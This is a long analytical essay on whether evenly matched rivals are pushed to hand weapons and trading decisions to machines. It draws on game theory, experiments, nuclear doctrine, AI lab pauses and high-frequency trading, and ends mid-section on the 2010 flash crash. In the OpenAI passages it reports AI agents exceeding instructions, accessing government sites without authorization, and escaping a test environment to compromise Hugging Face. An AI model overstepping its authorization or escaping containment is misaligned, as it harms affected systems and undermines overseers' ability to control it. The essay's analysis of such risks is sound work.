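| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | down 26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | down 8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | up 19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | up 23% |

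Being ahead went with less risk-taking among players who had just played Safe, but with slightly more among those who had just played Unsafe. One likely reason is that players can only get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe more often than their opponent, so a leader who has just chosen Unsafe again may simply be someone who nearly always does.

The researchers tried to account for such habits by including each player's first move in the model. The drop of 26 percent was barely significant with it (p = 0.048), and smaller and not significant without it (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, where the effect of position didn't depend on the previous moves, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The copying result is also less secure than it looks. When the researchers used a model that accounted for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, the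 estimated effect was less than half as large and just missed significance (p = 0.057).

The payoffs also suggest that some trailing players may have taken risks for the extra money rather than to catch up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose earned an extra 1.4 units in every round by choosing Unsafe and risked nothing. A losing army is not protected in this way, because its drones can still hit an ambulance.

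The experiment doesn't count against the parity claim either. If two players in a nine-round race always choose Safe, they tie and each earns 59. If one switches to Unsafe in the last round, that player wins outright and earns 110.4, but has a 10 percent chance of losing it all when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The average payoff is then about 99. One risky move is worth far more to a level player than to one who is three steps behind. But the regressions fit a straight line to position, so they could show risk-taking rising or falling with a player's lead, and couldn't show it peaking when players are level.

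Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model of how strategies spread through a population when people imitate successful players. It has four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. The model reproduces the general pattern of the results, although none of its strategies depends on who is ahead. The researchers offer the copying strategies as rough stand-ins for players who respond to being ahead or behind. But because the model fits without using position, it only weakly supports the idea that falling behind drives unsafe behavior.

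### Whether unequal contestants give up

The discouragement effect, a long-standing idea in economics, suggests that a weaker contestant who sees little chance of winning will try less hard rather than gamble desperately. The stronger contestant notices and relaxes, so total effort falls.

In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) reviewed the standard models of contests in which everyone chooses once. They concluded that theory gives no general reason to expect inequality between contestants to reduce total effort. Only one commonly used model, counting equivalent versions as one, fits that pattern exactly. In other models, inequality can raise total effort.

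One of their examples works like this, with costs made four times as steep so that the weaker player doesn't prefer to quit. Player 1's chance of winning a prize worth 1 is

p = ½ + r·e₁ − e₂/r,

where e₁ and e₂ are the two players' efforts and r is player 1's advantage. Effort e costs 2e². Player 1 keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains, which happens when 4e₁ = r. For player 2 the condition is 4e₂ = 1/r. Total effort is therefore (r + 1/r)/4, which is lowest when r is 1 and the players are equal. With r = 1.25, the stronger player's effort rises from 0.25 to about 0.31 and the weaker one's falls to 0.20. The total goes up slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, although player 1 now wins 73 percent of the time.

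This example does not support the view that losing drives delegation, because the weaker player still makes less effort and the stronger player makes more. If armies behaved this way, the side that was ahead would be the one loosening its rules.

In other models, whether inequality discourages effort depends on how the rivals are made unequal. With Tullock's formula and the earlier prize of 100, total effort is 50 when a unit of effort costs each side 1. Lowering one side's cost makes it stronger, and raising the other's makes it weaker. Costs of 0.75 and 1.75 reduce the total to 40, costs of 0.5 and 1.5 leave it at 50, and costs of 0.25 and 1.5 raise it to about 57.

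Drugov and Ryvkin note that in a series of battles, the leader may value the next win more than the follower does, because winning brings the leader closer to final victory, while the follower would only draw level and have to fight again. In some models, the follower then gives up. But they also cite a 2014 model by Alan Gelder in which the trailing side may make a last stand if losing the whole contest carries a penalty and the players discount the future. That is close to the case of the commander who values survival at 300.

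Evidence from real contests is also mixed. In the 4,776 professional darts matches that *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* analyzes, underdogs played worse as the skill gap grew, while favorites played somewhat better. The discouragement story predicts the underdogs' decline but not the favorites' improvement. One possible explanation in the paper is that favorites choke under the pressure of a close match. Drugov and Ryvkin also list studies of how a star's presence affects other athletes, which found negative effects in golf and chess but positive ones in sprinting, track and field, and swimming.

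Laboratory experiments let researchers separate effort from ability, which sports results can't do. *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) describes several in which people who fell behind gave up. In an experiment by Gill and Prowse, people who went second tried less hard after seeing their rival perform well. In a simulated patent race, Silipo found signs that players who fell behind dropped out when the two weren't cooperating. He also found that cooperation was common mainly when the players started level. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that level rivals may find it easier to hold back together.

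In *Not all Group Members are created Equal*, Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) had groups of three compete for a prize. Some groups had three members of medium ability, and others had one low, one medium and one high. Standard theory predicted the least effort when a mixed group faced a uniform one, but both kinds of group tried harder in that contest than against their own kind. The two had the same average ability, however, so neither was clearly the underdog. The paper also discusses an experiment by Brookins and co-authors in which average ability did differ between the groups. In that experiment, people tried harder when the contest was balanced.

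I would put limited weight on all of this for a more basic reason, which is that trying hard is different from taking a gamble. A discouraged army may stop training pilots and buying drones, and then let its remaining drones choose their own targets because that takes less work. Evidence that underdogs try less hard is therefore only weak evidence that they would keep their machines under control.

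### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed the "dead hand", that was meant to make nuclear retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* treats the system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

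The dead hand is an awkward example of delegation by a weaker state, because it dates from the 1980s, when the Soviet and American nuclear arsenals were roughly matched. Soviet leaders feared a sudden strike that would leave nobody to give the order to retaliate, and a country can fear that whether it is ahead, level or behind.

North Korea fits the theory better, since it is far weaker than the United States and South Korea combined. IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* records that North Korea's assembly passed a nuclear law on September 8, 2022. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, the law confirmed that Kim Jong Un alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control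 Association reads this as a response to the threat of a "decapitation" strike against the leadership, which American and South Korean forces have simulated in joint exercises. They have much less reason to attempt such a strike if killing the leader doesn't prevent retaliation.

"Automatically" need not mean that a machine decides. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, thought the wording might mean that a senior official would authorize the strike if Kim Jong Un were killed. Ellen Kim, in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, describes the change as automation of command "at lower levels of authority" and warns that it could make a crisis less stable. If Panda is right, Kim Jong Un has delegated to another person, and the law is weak evidence of machine autonomy. A government also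 has an incentive to exaggerate such a threat, because it deters an attacker who believes it, whether or not any automatic system exists.

A leader can want complete control while he is alive and automatic retaliation if he is killed, and Kim has not loosened his control in other respects. North Korea amended its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that it expands his authority over the nuclear forces. Nor has he softened the policy as North Korea has grown stronger. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Yong-sup Han, 2026) puts the arsenal at about 60 to 100 weapons and reports that the revised constitution codifies procedures for nuclear command and control.

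These cases show that a government may plan to give up control without being evenly matched with its enemy. But its motive differs from that of the commander by the river, who delegates to shoot sooner and improve her odds in a fight already under way. A government that fears decapitation wants to make sure its weapons will fire at all, and hopes that this will prevent the fight. The main risk is that a false alarm could start a nuclear war nobody had chosen.

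### What people support when a rival has the weapons

Fear of falling behind might also drive delegation through public opinion, if voters who dislike autonomous weapons come to accept them once a rival has them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans in 2013 and found that most, including most military personnel, opposed such weapons. Horowitz (2016), in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, found that people became more supportive when they heard that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries were developing them. In a lecture reported in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms "go away" when they learn that America's adversaries already have the technology.

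Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected to how Horowitz framed his questions. Some versions asked people to assume that the weapons would protect troops from attack and work better than the alternatives. Both points are disputed, so support under these assumptions may be a poor guide to what people would accept if they doubted them. Her objection is weaker for the questions about rivals, because a government can learn that an adversary is building a weapon.

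A later survey of 2,500 Americans, *AI on the Battlefield?*, also found that support rose when people learned that rivals were developing lethal AI weapons. But learning that allies were developing them raised support too, and fear can't easily explain that. People may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries are building it. If so, some of the apparent effect of rivalry comes from the weapon seeming normal.

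*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three co-authors ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support for using the weapons did not differ significantly between scenarios with a terrorist group and those with an aggressive state as the opponent. An aggressive state would usually be the closer match for a national army, so this is evidence against the idea that the public cares about parity, but only mild evidence, because terrorists and states differ in many other ways.

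People who learn that a rival is developing a weapon also learn little about who is ahead. A better experiment would describe the same rival as two years behind, level, or two years ahead, and compare support for delegation in each case. Even that would only measure what voters will tolerate, and a commander who is losing a battle may delegate without knowing whether voters would approve.

### Fear of falling behind between near-equals

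Defenders of the parity claim can reasonably reply that a side has most reason to fear losing its lead when the lead is small, because near-equal rivals are the most likely to swap places. Fear of falling behind may therefore be one way that parity creates pressure to delegate.

Suppose the gap in strength between two armies changes by a random amount each year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. An army that is 5 points ahead has about a 31 percent chance of being behind a year later, while one that is 20 points ahead has about a 2 percent chance. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model cuts its safety precautions because of a similar risk of falling behind.

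When uncertainty is greater, a side with a larger lead also fears falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that governments are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, and to worry about being overtaken. If the standard deviation in the example were 20 points, even the army that was 20 points ahead would have a 16 percent chance of falling behind within a year. Two rivals may therefore behave as if they were level even when one is ahead.

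The reply works well for a nervous leader and for a laggard within reach of the lead. It doesn't work for a side that is hopelessly behind, such as North Korea facing the United States, or the commander with a 5 percent chance who delegates because she is fighting for survival. Nobody has directly compared how often military rivals change places with how much autonomy they give their machines.

The leader's behavior can distinguish the two explanations. If closeness creates the fear, both sides, including the leader, should loosen their rules as the gap narrows. If being behind drives delegation, the leader should keep its people in control however small its lead, and the side behind should delegate more as the gap widens.

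## The case that rivals keep people in control

Commanders have selfish reasons to keep control of their weapons. The officer by the river may need to call off a strike because her own infantry crossed during the night or her government has just agreed to a ceasefire. Drones she can't redirect are less useful to her, however fast they are. If that loss is large enough, evenly matched rivals will keep people in control without a treaty or mutual trust, because neither would gain by delegating.

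If the loss is smaller, each side would gain by being the only one to delegate to AI. Restraint then depends on whether the two sides can monitor each other and expect to compete again.

### What a commander gives up

Paul Scharre fears that competition will force armies to hand over control, but he also explains why they should be reluctant. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that if fighting outpaces human decisions, political leaders will find their own forces operating "inside" their decision cycle. In Boyd's terms, this is the disadvantage a government hopes to impose on its enemy. The government might then struggle to limit or end the war.

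Recent incidents at OpenAI give this worry some support. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company disclosed cases in which its AI agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. In September 2026 the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence is useful in a weapon, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to call off the attack. Still, an agent with internet access has many more ways to exceed its orders than a drone that can only fly and dive. The worry is therefore most serious for software that plans whole operations.

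People may also judge confusing situations better than machines. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues this from his experience leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. But a child crouching beside a city street might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. Ramos thinks soldiers can infer intent from context and that AI "structurally cannot" replace them in close combat.

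Ramos's own story fits this argument badly. In 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized his men to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were among the wounded. Ramos says that AI comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. The incident is a good reason to give commanders better software, but it doesn't show that a person's final approval prevents mistakes.

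Ramos also says that AI does well in structured, repeatable settings and poorly in chaos, which was a fairer description a few years ago. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Software that can do this can cope with some situations that nobody prepared it for. The incident therefore weakens the argument about novelty, but it strengthens the one about weapons that commanders can't direct.

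However, the most capable models run in data centers, and if the enemy jams a drone's link, the drone has only its onboard computer. Whether a person judges better than the machine will depend on the machine and the task. An army could find out by testing both on the same scenes, including some staged by an opposing team to fool them. If the machine did better, this reason for keeping a person in control would no longer apply.

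The danger of hitting one's own side may restrain armies less than one would expect. Scharre notes that accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 percent of deaths in the forces in those years, which he describes as business as usual. The US military lost 30 people in four crashes while developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, but continued the program. The program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19. Its manager blamed a funding deadline, so an army may skip tests even without pressure from a rival.

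An army that tolerates losses like these may resemble the commanders in the river game who faced an accident penalty of only 2 and delegated even when the odds were very uneven.

### Spending and the definition of an arms race

Scharre wrote his 2021 article to challenge the phrase "AI arms race", using a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under that definition, an arms race occurs when two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked defense policies simultaneously raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, normal. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25 percent.

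Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions but spent far too little on military AI. Bloomberg Government had estimated American spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defense budget of more than $700 billion.

AI spending alone could hardly pass this test. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent in a year, it would have to jump from $5 billion to $75 billion. Letting an existing drone strike without approval may cost almost nothing, so an army could give its weapons much more autonomy with little change in its budget. Scharre thinks rivals could still end up in an "arms race in speed", like the one between predators and prey, and could field systems before they finish testing them. He therefore doesn't treat low AI spending as a sign of restraint.

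Budgets have grown since then. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but that covers drone purchases as well as research, so it isn't directly comparable with the $5 billion. The White House requested about $1.01 trillion for total defense spending that year, a 13 percent increase, and in January 2026 President Trump called for $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027. China has announced defense budget increases of about 7 percent a year since 2022 and publishes no total for military AI. If Congress approves such requests, American growth will be in Wallace's abnormal range. China's announced growth is outside that range, so the two countries still don't meet his definition unless China is spending much more than it admits.

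These figures can't show that parity makes governments spend more. Wallace counted only races between states with roughly comparable capabilities, so near-equality is part of his definition and can't also be a finding. To test the effect of parity, researchers would need to compare how fast spending grows among evenly matched rivals and among rivals who are far apart in strength.

### Equal rivals who meet again

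When the two commanders played only once, delegating was always better. Now suppose they face each other every night. A commander earns 50 on a night when both supervise, 60 when she alone delegates, and 40 when both delegate. Each supervises until she catches the other delegating, then delegates every night after that.

Let d be the weight a commander puts on the next night compared with tonight. It is lower if she is impatient or if the contest may end before then. Supervising every night is worth

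50 + 50d + 50d² + … = 50/(1 − d).

If the other side notices cheating at once and retaliates from the next night, cheating is worth 60 + 40d/(1 − d). Supervising is at least as good when

50 ≥ 60(1 − d) + 40d,

which means that d must be at least 0.5.

If the cheating goes unseen for three nights, the cheater earns 60 on each of them before dropping to 40. The condition becomes

50 ≥ 60(1 − d³) + 40d³,

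so d³ must be at least 0.5, and d at least about 0.79. If the cheating stays hidden for ten nights, d must be about 0.93.

If the commanders are perfectly patient, d is the chance that the war goes on for another night. When cheating stays hidden for three nights, a war with a one-in-five chance of ending each night is just long enough to sustain restraint, but a war with a one-in-four chance is too short.

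Whether the sides are evenly matched makes little difference over a wide range of odds. If delegating multiplies a side's odds by 7/3, as before, and the other side notices at once, a commander with a 30 percent chance of winning needs a weight of 0.5, the same as one with an even chance. A commander with a 20 percent chance needs about 0.4. The stronger side needs less in both cases. When the odds are very uneven, neither side wants to delegate, so no agreement is necessary.

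Restraint is only one possible outcome of this game. If each commander expects the other to delegate, both will delegate every night, however patient they are. Because they punish cheating forever, one false accusation ends their restraint for good.

This logic fails if a single battle settles everything, because d is then 0 and a cheater has no later punishment to fear. Years of mutual restraint in peacetime may therefore do little to prevent cheating once a war begins, when each side can change its software immediately. Cheating by delegating to AI can also shorten the war if it helps a commander destroy the other army, leaving nobody to retaliate.

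### Checking a rival's software

Inspectors can count missiles, but a rule requiring human approval may be a setting in a drone's software, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave. Examining the code closely enough to be sure might reveal how the drone recognizes targets and how to fool it, so an army could have good reason to refuse inspection even if it was following the rule.

The commander could look for clues in how the other side fights. If its drones always strike within two seconds of finding a vehicle, or keep striking when jamming has cut every link to their pilots, probably nobody is approving each attack. But a pilot may have approved a target before losing contact, and a single fast strike may only mean that the pilot was alert. She might need many nights of evidence, and the longer detection takes, the more the two sides must value the future for restraint to hold.

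Large-scale AI development leaves more physical traces. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, using the example of a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, the United States and China would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers.

Gan's illustrative payoffs to each country are 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 for a secret advance that the other side fails to answer in time. A country that others catch in time falls back to 1.0. If q is the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay when

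3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q ≤ 2.5,

or when q is at least about 0.32. Inspectors who caught about one cheat in three would be enough, provided that they caught it early.

Secretly catching up gets faster during the pause because computing power keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that stays paused. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months. Countries then have to pay for more intensive monitoring. Under Gan's cost assumptions, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

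Closer rivals have even less time to respond. If the trailing country matches the leader's computing power but its technology is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, evenly matched firms can pause together, but the main version lets each firm see immediately what the other is doing. Whether being evenly matched helps or hurts rivals may therefore depend on whether they can observe each other.

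### OpenAI's pause

Companies at the frontier of AI are close rivals, and in 2026 one of them stopped for a while. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that getting competitors to agree could be difficult. Later that month, Altman called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

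By then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. When frontier training resumed, it ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* says the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

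OpenAI reduced its AI systems' autonomy while competing closely with other companies, which is a counterexample to the idea that close rivals can only loosen their limits. It also fits the argument that accidents restrain the side that suffers them, since OpenAI had faced security breaches, resignations, and public warnings from former researchers.

But eleven days is a small sacrifice. In Gan's model of three racing labs, arriving eleven days after two otherwise equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3 to about 32.7 percent, while arriving six months late would lower it to about 24 percent. These odds are illustrative, but they suggest that a long pause would be much harder. We also can't tell from OpenAI's decision whether its rivals would have matched a longer pause.

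OpenAI has previously made its caution depend on its rivals. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It announced a rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026. During the September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It said it was still working toward full safety cases, which are rigorous arguments based on evidence.

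OpenAI both paused training and delayed a release that September, but these are different forms of restraint. A company can keep a dangerous model from customers while its own staff use it to build the next one, so a rival that sees no new product learns little about whether development has slowed.

Outsiders could help by checking what happens inside the companies. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot with four research organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. These restrictions make the pilot weaker evidence for a competitor deciding whether to match OpenAI's restraint.

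### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, during OpenAI's pause, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and give an independent board committee oversight. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

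The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements and includes no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. No Chinese developer signed it.

The accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan applied his model of racing labs to it and found that safety work alone would not stop the race. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. But the labs would also race harder, raising the share they devote to making models more capable from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

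Independent audits could still make restraint easier by revealing a broken promise sooner. In the commanders' game, cutting the detection delay from three nights to one lowers the weight the commanders must place on the future from 0.79 to 0.5. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and Google can't respond to a violation at OpenAI that only OpenAI's board and auditors know about.

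## High-frequency trading as a test of the race for speed

Financial markets are the best-measured example of machines racing for speed, because trading firms compete for similar prizes thousands of times a day and exchanges record when each firm's messages arrive. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers post and cancel orders within millionths of a second. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), by the late 2000s they had taken over most market making, the business of standing ready to buy and sell at quoted prices.

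### How a stale price pays the fastest firm

Most exchanges keep a list of standing orders and process incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker has a standing offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. The price of stock index futures jumps, and every trading firm's computer calculates that the share is now worth £10.03. The market maker sends a message to cancel its stale offer, while two rivals send orders to buy.

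The first rival's order reaches the exchange 40 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the jump, the market maker's cancellation after 45, and the second rival's order after 46. The first rival buys all 1,000 shares at £10.00 and makes £30 at the market maker's expense, which traders call latency arbitrage, or "sniping". The cancellation arrives too late, and no shares are left for the second rival. If the first rival had been six microseconds slower, the market maker would have withdrawn the offer and neither rival would have made anything. All three firms had the same information and understood it equally well.

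The market maker recovers its losses from investors through a wider spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices. If the three firms are equally fast, it loses two races out of three, at an average cost of £20 per jump. It also gives up the £10 it could expect to make by sniping somebody else's offer instead. Quoting prices is therefore worthwhile only if investors pay it £30 between jumps. With six equally fast firms, the average loss would be £25 and the profit given up £5, which is still £30 in total, so more competition between fast firms doesn't reduce what investors pay.

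It does make the firms spend more. Suppose there are a million such jumps a year, so that each of the three firms can expect £10 million, and a faster data link costs £4 million. A firm that buys the link alone wins nearly every race and makes about £26 million. If all three buy it, each makes £6 million, but a firm that doesn't buy it while the others do makes almost nothing, so all three buy it and end up worse off than if none had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

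### Shorter gaps and steady profits

This account of the race comes from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), which compares futures on the S&P 500 stock index, traded in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two prices should move together, but one often moves slightly before the other, and a firm can then profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one. These price gaps lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points, or $4 on a futures contract that pays $50 per point.

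Profits held steady because the size of a gap depends on how far the first price has jumped, not on the speed of anyone's equipment. Faster equipment affects who closes the gap and how soon. The researchers estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

A person takes roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a signal, so even in 2005, when the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds, it closed before anybody could press a key. The race that shortened it to 7 milliseconds therefore took no decisions away from people, because the competing firms had already handed those decisions to machines. The race is better evidence of what rivals do after they delegate than of why they delegate.

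### 71,000 races a day

Ordinary market data show who traded but not who tried and failed. To identify the failed attempts too, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which Britain's financial regulator had the legal power to demand. The records covered 43 trading days in 2015 and contained about 2.2 billion messages.

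The researchers counted an event as a race when at least two participants went after the same standing orders, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender couldn't have been reacting to the first. The fastest firms needed 29 microseconds to react to a message from the exchange, and the exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to send one.

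They found about 71,000 races a day. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's margin over the first loser was most often between 5 and 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and a mean of 79. In about 4 percent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because it went through a gateway that happened to be slower.

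Races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2. Together, the races cost about 0.5 basis points of the value traded outside them, or around 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent, and that the sums at stake were £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The global figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

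Newer measurements show that exchanges and trading systems are still extremely fast, but none repeats the London study. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) covers more than a year of trading in Nasdaq futures at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. A working trading system, in its faster setup, took about one microsecond to update its record of the market. Maciejewski did not investigate why orders arrive so close together, so we can't infer from the study whether winning margins have shrunk since 2015.

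Cryptocurrency trading has gone through a similar speedup. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines trades that swap one currency for another through a third because this is cheaper than swapping directly. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the two steps fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10. Profits per sequence also fell, unlike in the S&P 500 trade. The steady profits in the S&P 500 trade from 2005 to 2011 may therefore be a feature of that market rather than of speed races in general.

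### Faster trading that helps both sides

Some speed is useful to everyone. Early studies found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made prices more informative. A market maker that can correct a stale price quickly loses less to snipers, so it can offer investors better prices.

*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange lets the market maker update its quotes sooner but leaves fewer ordinary investors' orders waiting in the queue, where they partly protect the market maker from snipers. In the model, the spread widens only if news arrives often compared with ordinary orders. When investors trade frequently and news is rare, a faster exchange benefits both the market maker and the investors. The paper also reports a finding by Milionis and co-authors that faster processing on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger,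 reduces the losses of people who supply prices there.

This limits the comparison with war. An investor and a market maker both want the trade to happen, so cheaper trading can benefit both. The two commanders at the river want opposite outcomes, so neither benefits when the other's drones strike sooner.

### Whether equality drives the spending

The leading firms in London were almost evenly matched. Six of them won 82 percent of the races in FTSE 100 shares and had 85 percent of the losses. The most successful won 21 percent of races and lost 18 percent, while the second won 18 percent and lost 27 percent. Around the same time, the head of an American trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the US race.

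A few nearly equal rivals kept paying for tiny gains in speed, as the parity claim predicts. A simple calculation shows why being evenly matched might matter. Suppose two firms compete for the £60 million a year at stake in Britain, and the difference between their arrival times varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds.

| A firm's average position | Chance of winning | Value of being 1 microsecond faster | Value of being 20 microseconds faster |
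|---|---|---|---|
| 20 microseconds ahead | 98% | £0.3 million | £1.4 million |
| Level | 50% | £2.4 million | £28.6 million |
| 20 microseconds behind | 2% | £0.4 million | £28.6 million |

A firm that is level with its rivals has by far the most to gain from a small improvement in speed. But a firm that is 20 microseconds behind gains just as much from a large improvement as a level firm does. If firms gain speed in big steps, such as by buying a new microwave link between two cities, a level firm has no more reason to buy the link than a firm that is behind.

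The London data can't show that being evenly matched made the firms spend on speed. Firms that fall behind stop winning and may leave, so the survivors will be closely matched whatever made them spend. A large enough prize would also attract heavy spending from unequal firms. The sniping model doesn't help separate these explanations, because it assumes that the fast firms are identical.

Much of the contest is between unequal opponents. The top six firms took about 80 percent of the standing orders bought or sold in races, but had posted only about 42 percent of them. On balance, they were racing each other to profit from slower participants. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research on dark pools, private trading venues that take their prices from public exchanges. When those prices were stale, high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of between 96 and 99 percent of trades.

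None of these studies compares spending in close races with spending in races where one firm has a clear lead. Such a comparison would be difficult because, as Capponi and Zhu (2025) point out in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, traditional trading firms keep their investments in speed private.

### The decisions people kept

People at these firms still choose the strategies, decide how much money to risk and switch systems off, but they don't approve individual orders. Taking 200 milliseconds to approve one would add a delay more than 4,000 times the median winning margin in London. A trader watching a screen supervises the strategy as a whole (on the loop) but doesn't take part in decisions about particular orders (out of the loop).

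Speed also affects where a firm can use modern AI. Maciejewski describes trading systems that have from a few to a few tens of microseconds to process each packet of market data. A large language model takes far longer than that to respond, so it is poorly suited to deciding whether to snipe a stale price. It could help with the slower work that people kept when they stopped approving orders, such as writing trading software, interpreting news or proposing risk limits.

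If firms also hand the choice of strategy to AI, the race for microseconds will be a poor explanation for that decision, since firms don't need to respond within a microsecond to a strategy that takes an afternoon to choose. They might do it because AI is cheaper or makes better choices. Firms have good commercial reasons not to reveal how much of this work they have handed over.

### The flash crash of May 2010

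On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This is the official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*.

That rule was dangerous because volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If traders exchange 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If they then pass the same contracts back and forth faster, volume rises and the program sells more, even though there are no new buyers.

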